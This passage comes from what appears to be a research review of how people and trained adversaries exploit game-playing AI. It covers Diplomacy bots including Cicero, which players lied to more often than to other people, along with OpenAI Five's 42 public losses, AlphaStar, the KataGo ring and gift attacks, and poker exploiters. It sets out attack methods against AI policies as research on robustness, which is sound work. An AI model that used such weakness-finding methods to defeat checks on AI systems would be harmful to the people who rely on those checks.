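Yet a single DORA among six SearchBots averaged only 11.0%, less than an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues think that DORA had settled on conventions unlike those of human players. In Diplomacy, a supporting order must match the other unit's move exactly, so players who expect different moves from each other cannot cooperate. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly when they played together. A newcomer facing six copies of one program may therefore score poorly because the copies work well together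 and the newcomer doesn't share their conventions, even if the program is weak when it plays among different kinds of players.

A later tournament with people confirmed that DORA was weak when it played among other kinds of players. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered a retrained version in games with one bot and six people. Its average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An expert who reviewed its games said he would love to play in a game with it, because his chances of winning outright would rise dramatically.

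### Anonymous games and what they prevent

The main purpose of the 2022 tournament was to test Diplodocus, a bot that learned by self-play but paid a penalty for straying too far from human habits. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human players. Four bots played 50 games each:

| Bot | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
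| BRBot (a newly trained version) | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Players knew that every game included a bot but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues made the games anonymous because people might otherwise have ganged up on the bot. All seven powers start roughly equal, and players could easily agree to attack the bot without speaking. To discourage collusion, the researchers also paid people by the hour instead of by results.

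These precautions make sense for measuring strength, but they remove most of the conditions needed to test exploitability. One person played 57 of the 200 games, which might have been enough to learn a good deal about a known opponent, but that person could not tell which of the other six players was the bot, or which of the four bots it was. Players were also paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by finding a weakness. The tournament shows that Diplodocus could compete with players of mixed ability, but its developers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to prove it better than the best of them.

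Bakhtin and colleagues recognise that knowing other players' styles is an important part of Diplomacy, so they asked three experts to review 28 games each without knowing which bot was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but one thought it "quite predictable" what made Diplodocus-Low change alliances and called this potentially exploitable. Another noticed that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had refused it, and often tried to side with someone who was attacking it. A returning opponent could try to exploit such habits, but nobody had the chance. Expert opinions are also only suggestions about where to look. The third reviewer considered Diplodocus-Low "very weak", although it had one of the best results in the tournament.

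SearchBot's earlier results against the public have the same limitation. It played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net, with an average score of 26.6%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues noticed that it sometimes struggled late in the game, when one power was about to win and SearchBot might keep attacking the players it needed to help stop the leader. An opponent who knew this might have tried to get ahead and relied on the others to keep fighting each other. But SearchBot used several accounts, and its developers kept fixing and improving it over the three months, so opponents couldn't recognise it by name or study a fixed policy.

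### Cicero and the league that did not know

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first program to play full-press Diplomacy at human level. Because it exchanges messages with other players, people can try to manipulate it as well as exploit it, and it can try to influence them. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how a language model writes Cicero's messages and a separate planning system chooses its moves.

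Cicero doesn't try to label messages as true or false. For each rival, an imitation network first forecasts what a human-like player would do after the conversation so far. The planner then adjusts the forecast for what the rival stands to gain. In simplified form, the predicted probability of an action $a$ is

$$p(a)\propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the imitation network's probability, $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value to the rival, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the prediction closer to $\tau$. Suppose a neighbour promises to withdraw. The network puts withdrawal at 80% and attack at 20%, but attacking would be worth 0.10 more to the neighbour. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the weight on attack is multiplied by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, and the predicted chance of attack becomes 1.48/(1.48 + 0.80), or about 65%. A promise therefore carries little weight when breaking it would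 pay well. In one example from the paper, England offers to leave the English Channel if Cicero's armies move out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects the exchange because it would leave Cicero too vulnerable.

Cicero's own messages are another possible weakness. The language model bases them on the moves Cicero plans to make, which helps it coordinate with allies but also means that an enemy who asks about its plans might get an honest answer. The developers added a filter to remove messages that would lower Cicero's expected score. In a test on 127 situations, experts preferred messages that passed the filter over blocked ones 62% of the time, so the filter helped but was far from reliable.

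Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first because the six opponents in each game share whatever Cicero doesn't win. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

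Opponents met Cicero about three times on average, but usernames were hidden and nobody told the players that they were facing an AI. They could respond to its behaviour within a game but could not use what they had learned about it in the next. Only one player is known to have suspected a bot, in a chat after a game. The league was therefore a good test of whether Cicero could compete with unsuspecting people, but not of what those people would have done if they had recognised it and tried to deceive it.

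### When players knew that Cicero was there

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) told players in advance that some opponents would be AIs. Over 24 games, people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Players recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation and guessed which opponents were AIs. They also marked each message they received as truthful or a lie, and each message they sent as truthful, a lie or neutral.

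A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games, but Cicero held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. The gap in supply centres is clearer evidence of Cicero's strength. People who played Austria finished with an average of 1.0 centres, compared with 7.9 for Cicero, and those who played Turkey finished with 1.1, compared with 6.9. People and Cicero finished almost level when playing Italy.

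Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. They used software to find these cases, and also to find broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and then did something else. The other columns come from the players' own markings:

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions adopted | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the sender marked as lies | Messages the recipient suspected |
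|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% | 5.3% | – |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% | – | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% | – | – |

The lying rates in the table differ from the published ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent. People sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent one another, so the table divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient. People still lied to Cicero more often, but at two to three times the rate rather than six. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, players had begun to adapt to a habit of the AI, something the anonymous league had made almost impossible.

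The study is good evidence that people tried to deceive Cicero, but weak evidence about how easily they could. Cicero adopted people's suggestions less than half as often as other people did, which suggests that it was harder to talk into a move. But a suggestion can be honest and good for both sides, so rejecting one does not necessarily mean resisting a lie. The lie counts also do not show how much the liars gained.

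Cicero changed people's plans about half as often per attempt as other people did. People suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the software found fewer broken commitments in its messages than in people's. The software's finding is weak evidence, because experts who checked a sample of its detections found only about half to be correct. People's suspicions were also unreliable, since recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

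Cicero's victories do not seem to have depended on talk. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies exchange normal messages, bare statements about moves or random messages from old games. The kind of message did not significantly affect how many centres a copy held at the end. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, while the best kind of message added about 0.2 compared with random ones. Messages might matter more in games with people, but the result gives little reason to credit Cicero's success to manipulation.

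The evidence that people could recognise Cicero is weaker than it looks. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured recognition with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of players labelled as AIs who really were AIs with the share of AIs who were caught. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and they conclude that people could reliably identify the bot. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so someone who labelled every opponent an AI would have scored about 0.8. Players also treated Cicero differently, which is better evidence that they could often tell. Returning players scored higher than first-timers, as one would expect if people learn to recognise Cicero with experience.

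A smaller follow-up, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), showed players the moves or messages that Cicero would have chosen in their place, with the kind of advice varying at random from turn to turn. Cicero held roughly half of the seats and won eight of the twelve games, only about two more than if all players had been equally skilled. Advice on moves helped beginners compete with veterans, while advice on messages alone was associated with slightly worse results. This fits the view that Cicero's strength was in its moves, though twelve games are too few to establish it.

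### Language models since Cicero

Newer Diplomacy research has mostly tested language models against other programs. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play the full-press game without special training, and used it to compare models and study how they persuade one another. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a specially trained language model at no-press Diplomacy. It pits one agent against six copies of another, as in SearchBot's test, but no people play. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) includes a human result for comparison, but in a single-player version of the game. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics that people and models use when they negotiate, but does not have people look for a model's weaknesses over many games.

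The games with Cicero therefore remain the main evidence on how people fare against a Diplomacy program that negotiates, but they are a poor guide to current language models. Cicero's messages came from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Duffy and colleagues treat a model with 24 billion as small. A current model might be far more persuasive than Cicero, but it might also be easier to deceive if it lacks a separate planner that checks whether a promise is worth keeping.

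## Weaknesses found by crowds of players and by trained adversaries

The poker and Diplomacy studies relied on small groups of experts or on players who did not know which opponent was the AI. Developers have also searched for weaknesses on a larger scale, some by inviting members of the public to beat a system however they could, and others by training a program solely to beat one.

### Visitors against a one-on-one Dota 2 bot

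Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero", while weak computer-controlled units called creeps march from each base towards the other. Some tournaments also include a one-on-one version. In August 2017, OpenAI's bot for that version played several leading professionals. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it beat Arteezy 10–0, the top one-on-one player Sumail 6–0, and the former world champion Dendi 2–0.

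Professionals won a few games against earlier versions that week. Pajkatt won one by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early and baiting the bot into fights. OpenAI then added that purchase to the bot's training. Sumail won two of three games against the previous day's version, but he called the current one "unbeatable".

OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, the tournament where Dendi played it, and let visitors try to beat it by any means possible. They played more than 1,000 games and found several methods that worked:

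- Some players lured the bot's creeps into chasing them as soon as the creeps appeared. With dozens of creeps following the player around the map, the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start. They used the extra speed to get an early kill, then had to turn that lead into a second one.
- Several highly rated players killed the bot early on by landing three to five damage spells in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

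The creep trick depended more on an unusual idea than on skill. OpenAI explained that situations very different from those in training could still confuse the bot. The bot had learned mainly by playing against itself, so if neither copy lured creeps away, it had no chance to learn how to respond. The professionals had played at most about ten games each, against versions that changed almost daily. The visitors had many more attempts between them and no reason to play conventionally. OpenAI did not report how many games the visitors won, so the event shows that the bot had weaknesses but not how exploitable it was.

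### The 42 games that OpenAI Five lost

OpenAI Five, the program for the full five-on-five game, lost to two strong teams in August 2018 (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). After much more training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a little over three days, in an event called the Arena, to learn how far it was "exploitable" or could "otherwise be reliably beaten" (OpenAI, 2019).

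OpenAI Arena was a much better test of exploitability than an anonymous league because players knew they were facing OpenAI's program, could play it again and could share what they learned. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so everyone played against the same fixed policy. The game had restrictions, such as a choice of 17 heroes instead of 117.

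*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 human teams. Twenty-nine of those teams won the other 42 games.

People often left a game once they were losing, and some quit right after the teams had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the program. That is reasonable for most of them, although they note that a few people probably left for technical or personal reasons. Counting these games as wins changes the win rate only slightly, as the second row shows. The last row uses the 24% win rate that GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported for teams with at least one win.

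| Games counted | Number of games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.6% |
| Games that nobody abandoned | 4,117 | 42 | 1.0% |
| Games by the 29 teams that won at least once | about 175 | 42 | 24% |

The abandoned games matter mainly because they made up 43% of the total, which left far fewer than 7,257 serious attempts to find a weakness. The average team played only 2.3 games, which is hardly enough to learn an opponent's habits. If GamesBeat's figure pools all their games, the 29 successful teams played about six each. Their 24% win rate overstates the chances of teams that tried that hard, because it leaves out those that never won. Even so, it suggests that some teams were much more likely to win than others.

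One team won ten of the 42 games that humans won against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the wins came in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the streak.

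According to ONE Esports, the team avoided group fights, where the program was strong, and attacked along separate lanes. The players also killed the program's creeps before they reached the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so this protected the base while the players were away. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, because the program was slow to defend its Ancient, the structure whose loss ends the game.

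An overall win rate hides a result like this because it averages over every team that played. One team with a reliable method is enough to show that a policy is exploitable, however badly the other 3,192 teams did. The 99.4% win rate still indicates how hard the weakness was to find and use. The first human win came after 459 games. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord, but wins stayed rare. WIN.gg reports that three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. Another 26 won in the remaining 6,257, only a slightly higher rate.

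Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". That is consistent with the results, since the ten-win method needed five coordinated players. But Brockman acknowledged on Twitter that the hand-scripted parts of the program were a clear weakness that more training would not remove. OpenAI had planned the Arena as the program's last competitive event, so other teams had little time to copy the ten-win method.

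### What AlphaStar's opponents could learn

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, faced much less of this kind of scrutiny. StarCraft II is a fast war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the team trained a league of agents and drew a different agent from the best mixture of them for each game. A player therefore could not study his next opponent by playing the current one.

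MaNa won a live game the following month. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes his win to his finding and exploiting a blatant failure in how AlphaStar managed its units. However, his opponent was a new prototype that had trained for only seven days and saw the map through a more human-like camera view, so his win is little evidence of whether the agents that had beaten him shared the weakness.

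AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which games were against the AI. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did when players used their usual mix of strategies. The final version played 30 games with each of the three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

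Opponents could respond to AlphaStar's play within a game of about ten minutes, but they could not knowingly seek a rematch to try an idea again. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that such games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

Some players identified AlphaStar anyway. Scientific American reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and saw actions in the replays that would be very hard for a person to perform. DeepMind cut that stage of testing short and spread the final games over several accounts. This protected the measurement of AlphaStar's strength but prevented the players who had identified it from looking for weaknesses.

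DeepMind searched for weaknesses during training by using "main exploiters", agents whose only task was to beat the current main agents. The main agents then learned from playing against them. The exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze agents from several training methods and trained a new exploiter against each agent until the exploiter stopped improving. Agents from league training and a related method were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. But the exploiters still won more than half of their games against agents from every method, so none of the agents was close to an equilibrium. AlphaStar may have had similar weaknesses that its own exploiters did not find.

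### How KataGo lost to a weak player

Go allows a direct comparison between the weaknesses people found by themselves and those a trained adversary found. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

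Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The first weakness it found was almost a technicality. In Go, either player may pass, and the game ends when both do. The adversary led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They trained again, and the new adversary found the weakness that made the research famous. It works like this:

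1. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere.
3. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues say that someone who had played Go for only a few months might see how to save the ring. The adversary itself ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade, over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

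Letting KataGo look further ahead did not solve the problem. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, a search that can take over an hour on high-end home computers. The researchers also took five board positions from lost games and let KataGo examine a billion possible positions from each, and it chose a losing move every time.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that ring-shaped groups are too rare in the games KataGo plays against itself for it to learn to judge them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had not exploited this weakness either, even though enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and anybody could download it. Most of them used it to practise or to analyse games, and few had a reason to play as strangely as the adversary does. In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passed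 90% before the tenth move, and the trap did not close until move 189. An ordinary player that far behind would probably have abandoned the plan or resigned.

The adversary also practiced far more than any person could, training on about a million games. Someone playing ten games a day would need roughly 280 years to play that many. Years of public use were therefore not a thorough search for weaknesses, though they could easily have been mistaken for one.

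### What a person could do with the same idea

The weakness was much easier to use than to find. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the method from the adversary's games, played unaided against the strongest bot available on the KGS server, a customised version of KataGo, and won 14 of 15 games. With so few games, his true win rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, but a top professional would normally expect to lose to such a bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional could beat practically anyone.

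The method also worked against programs other than KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero on a setting that top professionals can't normally beat. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

The adversary did much worse against programs other than KataGo, its original target. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). One reason is that it still chose moves as if its opponents would reply like KataGo. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adjust it to whatever the opponent did. His 14 wins out of 15 are not directly comparable with these figures, because he was playing a bot based on KataGo, and Wang and colleagues report no human win rate against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Still, the adversary loses to beginners, so winning even 3.5% of games against superhuman programs suggests that they share KataGo's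 weakness.

### Three defences and how they failed

Once a weakness is public, developers can try to repair it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, tested the repair made by KataGo's developer and two of the group's own by training a new adversary against each repaired program.

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. With this training, KataGo learned to beat the original adversary but not the new ones. One of these used a ring attack again. Another used the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones to set up the recapture of one. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and KataGo loses a large part of the board.

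For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had trained against, but a new version of the ring attack defeated it.

The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness.

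In the results below, "visits" are roughly the number of positions the defending program examined before each move. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

| Defending program | New adversary's method | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
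| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last of the nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary did well against a fast version of the nine-round program but hardly ever won once the program searched more deeply. But new attacks still took fairly little computing power. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target, and the last of the nine adversaries needed 26%. Human experts could also carry out several of the new attacks.

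Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. Training against enough different attacks might therefore work, but there are many variations to cover. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that ring fights differ in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it, the number of liberties and much else. He expects any one adversary to settle on one or two flaws and miss many others.

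### Poker programs and a simple search

Researchers have found the same gap between winning and being hard to exploit in poker programs, which are built very differently from Go programs. The gap is therefore not unique to Go, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling showed that bots which had done well in computer poker competitions were highly exploitable. Their method, local best response, needs no training but requires access to the bot's policy.

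At each decision, the method works out how likely the bot is to hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played so far. It then compares folding, calling and a few sizes of bet, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. If the pot is $P$, the value of a bet $b$ is

$$fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+b)-(1-w)b\big]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the bot folds and $w$ is the exploiter's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the exploiter has a weak hand that would win 30% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the bot would fold to a bet of 10 in 60% of cases, and the exploiter would win only 20% of the time when called, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4. The exploiter therefore bluffs.

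This way of playing is crude because it never plans a later bet, so a bot that loses heavily to it must have large weaknesses. Competitions had not revealed those weaknesses because the other bots were designed to play well in general, not to attack one particular opponent.

An exploiter's failure to profit is much weaker evidence than its success. Local best response, an older automated method, could not beat DeepStack, but it also missed much of the available gain against random play in Timbers and colleagues' test. As Wang and colleagues note, it relies on rules of thumb specific to poker, so it could not have found KataGo's weakness. People would also struggle to copy it, because they can't keep track of exact probabilities for over a thousand possible hands. They could use the ring attack because they could understand it as a plan.

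### What the adversaries had that people usually lack

Trained adversaries do not always exploit a program so easily. *Beyond Reasoning* trained a separate exploiter for each seat in three-player Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned about 1.0 points a round against an early version of the program and less against later ones. Either the program became harder to exploit as it trained, or its remaining weaknesses became harder for this type of exploiter to find.

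An adversary's access to its target also matters. Wang and colleagues' adversary could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could query the network about any position without limit. It could also play unlimited games against a target that never changed. Someone playing against a company's system over the internet would normally have neither advantage. In Diplomacy, DORA's black-box adversary succeeded without being able to query the network, but it too could practise against a fixed program for as long as it needed.

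Tseng and colleagues suggest that a developer might update a program while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that they can't practise against a version that stays the same. Keeping the program private protects it less reliably. Tencent has not released the code for its program FineArt, yet people beat FineArt with the ring attack, which researchers had discovered by practising on a freely available program.

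## Laboratory games in which many people play an algorithm or a language model

Economists and psychologists have studied how people play against machines in games simple enough to explain in a few minutes. The programs are far weaker than KataGo or Libratus, but laboratory experiments have advantages over a match against four professionals. Hundreds of people can take part, so one unusual player hardly affects the average. Researchers can assign opponents at random and include a control group that plays other people, which shows how much of the behaviour is specific to machines. Because the payoffs are simple, researchers can often calculate the most that anybody could have won. Few of the experiments below have all of these advantages, and it matters which ones are missing.

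### Opponents that favour one move

The simplest test uses a program that mixes its moves in fixed but unwise proportions. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, review several such experiments. In one from 1972, John Fox had people play 200 rounds against a computer that chose its first option 60% of the time, when the equilibrium share was about 43%. These were the person's payoffs:

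| | Computer's first option | Computer's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first option | 6 | −5 |
| Person's second option | −2 | 1 |

Against this computer, the person's first option earns an average of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.6 a round, and the second loses 0.8. If both sides played the equilibrium, the person would lose about 0.29 a round. Always choosing the first option therefore earns about 1.89 more than equilibrium play, and this difference is the computer's exploitability. People began by choosing the first option slightly more than half the time and slowly approached 75%. At that rate they would earn 1.0 a round, which is about two-thirds of the possible gain over equilibrium play.

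People tend not to notice smaller mistakes. In an earlier experiment, Shachat and Swarthout varied how far a program strayed from its equilibrium strategy, which was to choose one option two-thirds of the time. People began moving towards the best response only when the program was more than 15% away from that figure.

Programs that learn are harder to predict because their choices change with the results. Shachat and Swarthout tested two programs that keep a score for each option, raise it after good results and choose high-scoring options more often. The reinforcement learner mainly raises the score of the option it chose. Experience-weighted attraction can also raise the scores of options it didn't choose, based on what they would have earned. The researchers set both programs' parameters to match how pairs of people had played.

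In one of their games, a pursuer wins 1 point if both players choose Left, 2 if both choose Right and nothing otherwise. The evader loses whatever the pursuer wins. In equilibrium, both choose Left two-thirds of the time and the pursuer earns an average of 0.667 points a round. Two people played each other for 23 rounds, then the researchers secretly replaced each person's opponent with an algorithm for the rest of the session.

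Pursuers averaged 0.671 points a round against people, 0.683 against the reinforcement learner and 0.721 against the experience-weighted attraction algorithm. Only the last figure differed significantly from the result against people. Shachat and Swarthout attribute this difference to the algorithm adjusting too little, rather than to better human play. When people chose Left too rarely, the algorithm moved in the right direction but stayed too close to a 50–50 mix. The pursuers still exploited this weakness, though they may not have noticed it.

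That gain is weak evidence. It came from one of six comparisons of earnings, and the human pairs in this game came from an earlier study that used index cards instead of computers, so people were not randomly assigned to play with a human or a program. Because the switch was secret, people also had no reason to look for patterns typical of a machine.

Testers looking for simple habits of this kind might now do better to use a language model than human players. The language-model agent in Cross and colleagues' study did about as well as people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people in the 300-round rock-paper-scissors task described earlier, this time with 15 bots. Leading models from 2025 won more often than people and did so against more complex bots.

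### Leading an algorithm in a market game

An opponent that learns can also be led, if a player gives up some profit now to change what it does later. Economists call this strategic teaching. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people do it in a 40-round market game with 681 first-time players, most of them online. The person and a computer each ran a firm and chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. If the person produced $q$ and the computer $c$, the person's profit was

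$$(108-q-c)\,q$$

as long as total output was no more than 109. Beyond that the price stayed at zero, and each firm lost 1 for every unit it made. In equilibrium both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296 a round.

Players knew that they faced a computer with a fixed rule, but not which of five rules it followed:

- **Best response** chose the most profitable answer to the person's last output, which is $(108-q)/2$.
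- **Fictitious play** answered the person's whole record of outputs in the same way.
- **Imitation** copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round.
- **Reinforcement** favoured outputs close to those that had earned well.
- **Trial and error** kept raising or lowering its output for as long as its profit grew.

All the rules included some randomness. Someone who always produces 54 will push the best-response computer down to 27, and then earns (108 − 81) × 54 = 1,458 a round while the computer earns 729. The person gives up some profit in the first round at 54, earning only 972 if the computer is still producing 36.

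One player found something better and repeated a cycle of four outputs. Leaving out the randomness, it works like this:

| Person's output | Computer's answer to the previous round | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market drives the computer out for a round, and the person profits over the next three. This player averaged 1,520 a round, close to the 1,522 earned by the best possible cycle. A player can therefore exploit the rule for up to about 226 a round above equilibrium, while a constant output of 54 gains 162. After two of three games against the rule, the player left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

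Most people did much less well. Dürsch and colleagues conclude that people exploited every rule except imitation. They base this mainly on people earning more than the computer, but a firm can out-earn its rival by overproducing, which lowers both firms' profits. First-time players out-earned four of the programs, yet averaged less than the 1,296 each firm earns when both play the equilibrium. They fell slightly short against best response, fictitious play and trial and error, and further short against reinforcement.

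Returning players did better than first-timers, averaging more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play. Against the best-response computer, 32% of returning players produced at least 50 in nearly every round, compared with 19% of first-timers. Practice probably helped, but online players chose whether to return and could pick the same opponent again, so those who returned may have been keener or more successful to begin with.

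On average, first-time players earned less against reinforcement than against any other rule except imitation, yet nine of the ten best results came against reinforcement. The top scores would therefore have been a misleading guide to which program was weakest. The highest, an average of 2,117 a round, went to a player who was lucky that the algorithm had settled on an output of about 10.

Imitation was the hardest rule to exploit, but it was also a poor way to make money. No first-time player reached the equilibrium profit against it. Whenever the price covers the cost, the firm that produces more earns more, so the imitator copied any increase in output and profits fell for both sides.

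Pay affected how people played. Laboratory participants earned money in proportion to their profits, while online players competed only for a place in a high-score table. Average output was 42.3 in the laboratory and 48.7 online. When Dürsch and colleagues paid additional laboratory participants a flat fee or nothing, average output was about 48, so pay explained the gap better than location did. Unpaid public challenges may lead to more aggressive play for the same reason.

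The study had no control group in which people played each other. In a similar 25-round experiment between people, average output was 9% below equilibrium, compared with 17% above it for the paid participants who faced computers. That suggests people are more aggressive towards machines, but the two experiments differed in other ways.

### Taking an AI's cooperation without returning it

Leading an algorithm takes some insight into how it works, but other experiments test only whether people will take advantage of a partner that cooperates. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments with almost 2,000 people in all. Every game was one-shot, meaning that each person met one partner once. Some participants knew their partner was an AI, and others knew it was an anonymous person. The AI reproduced the choices people had made in the same game.

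In the Trust game, the first player can stop, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player to decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation pays 70 each and mutual defection 30 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the other with nothing. Chicken is similar, except that mutual defection is the worst result for both. In the Stag Hunt, defecting on a cooperator pays less than cooperating with them. Each point was worth two cents.

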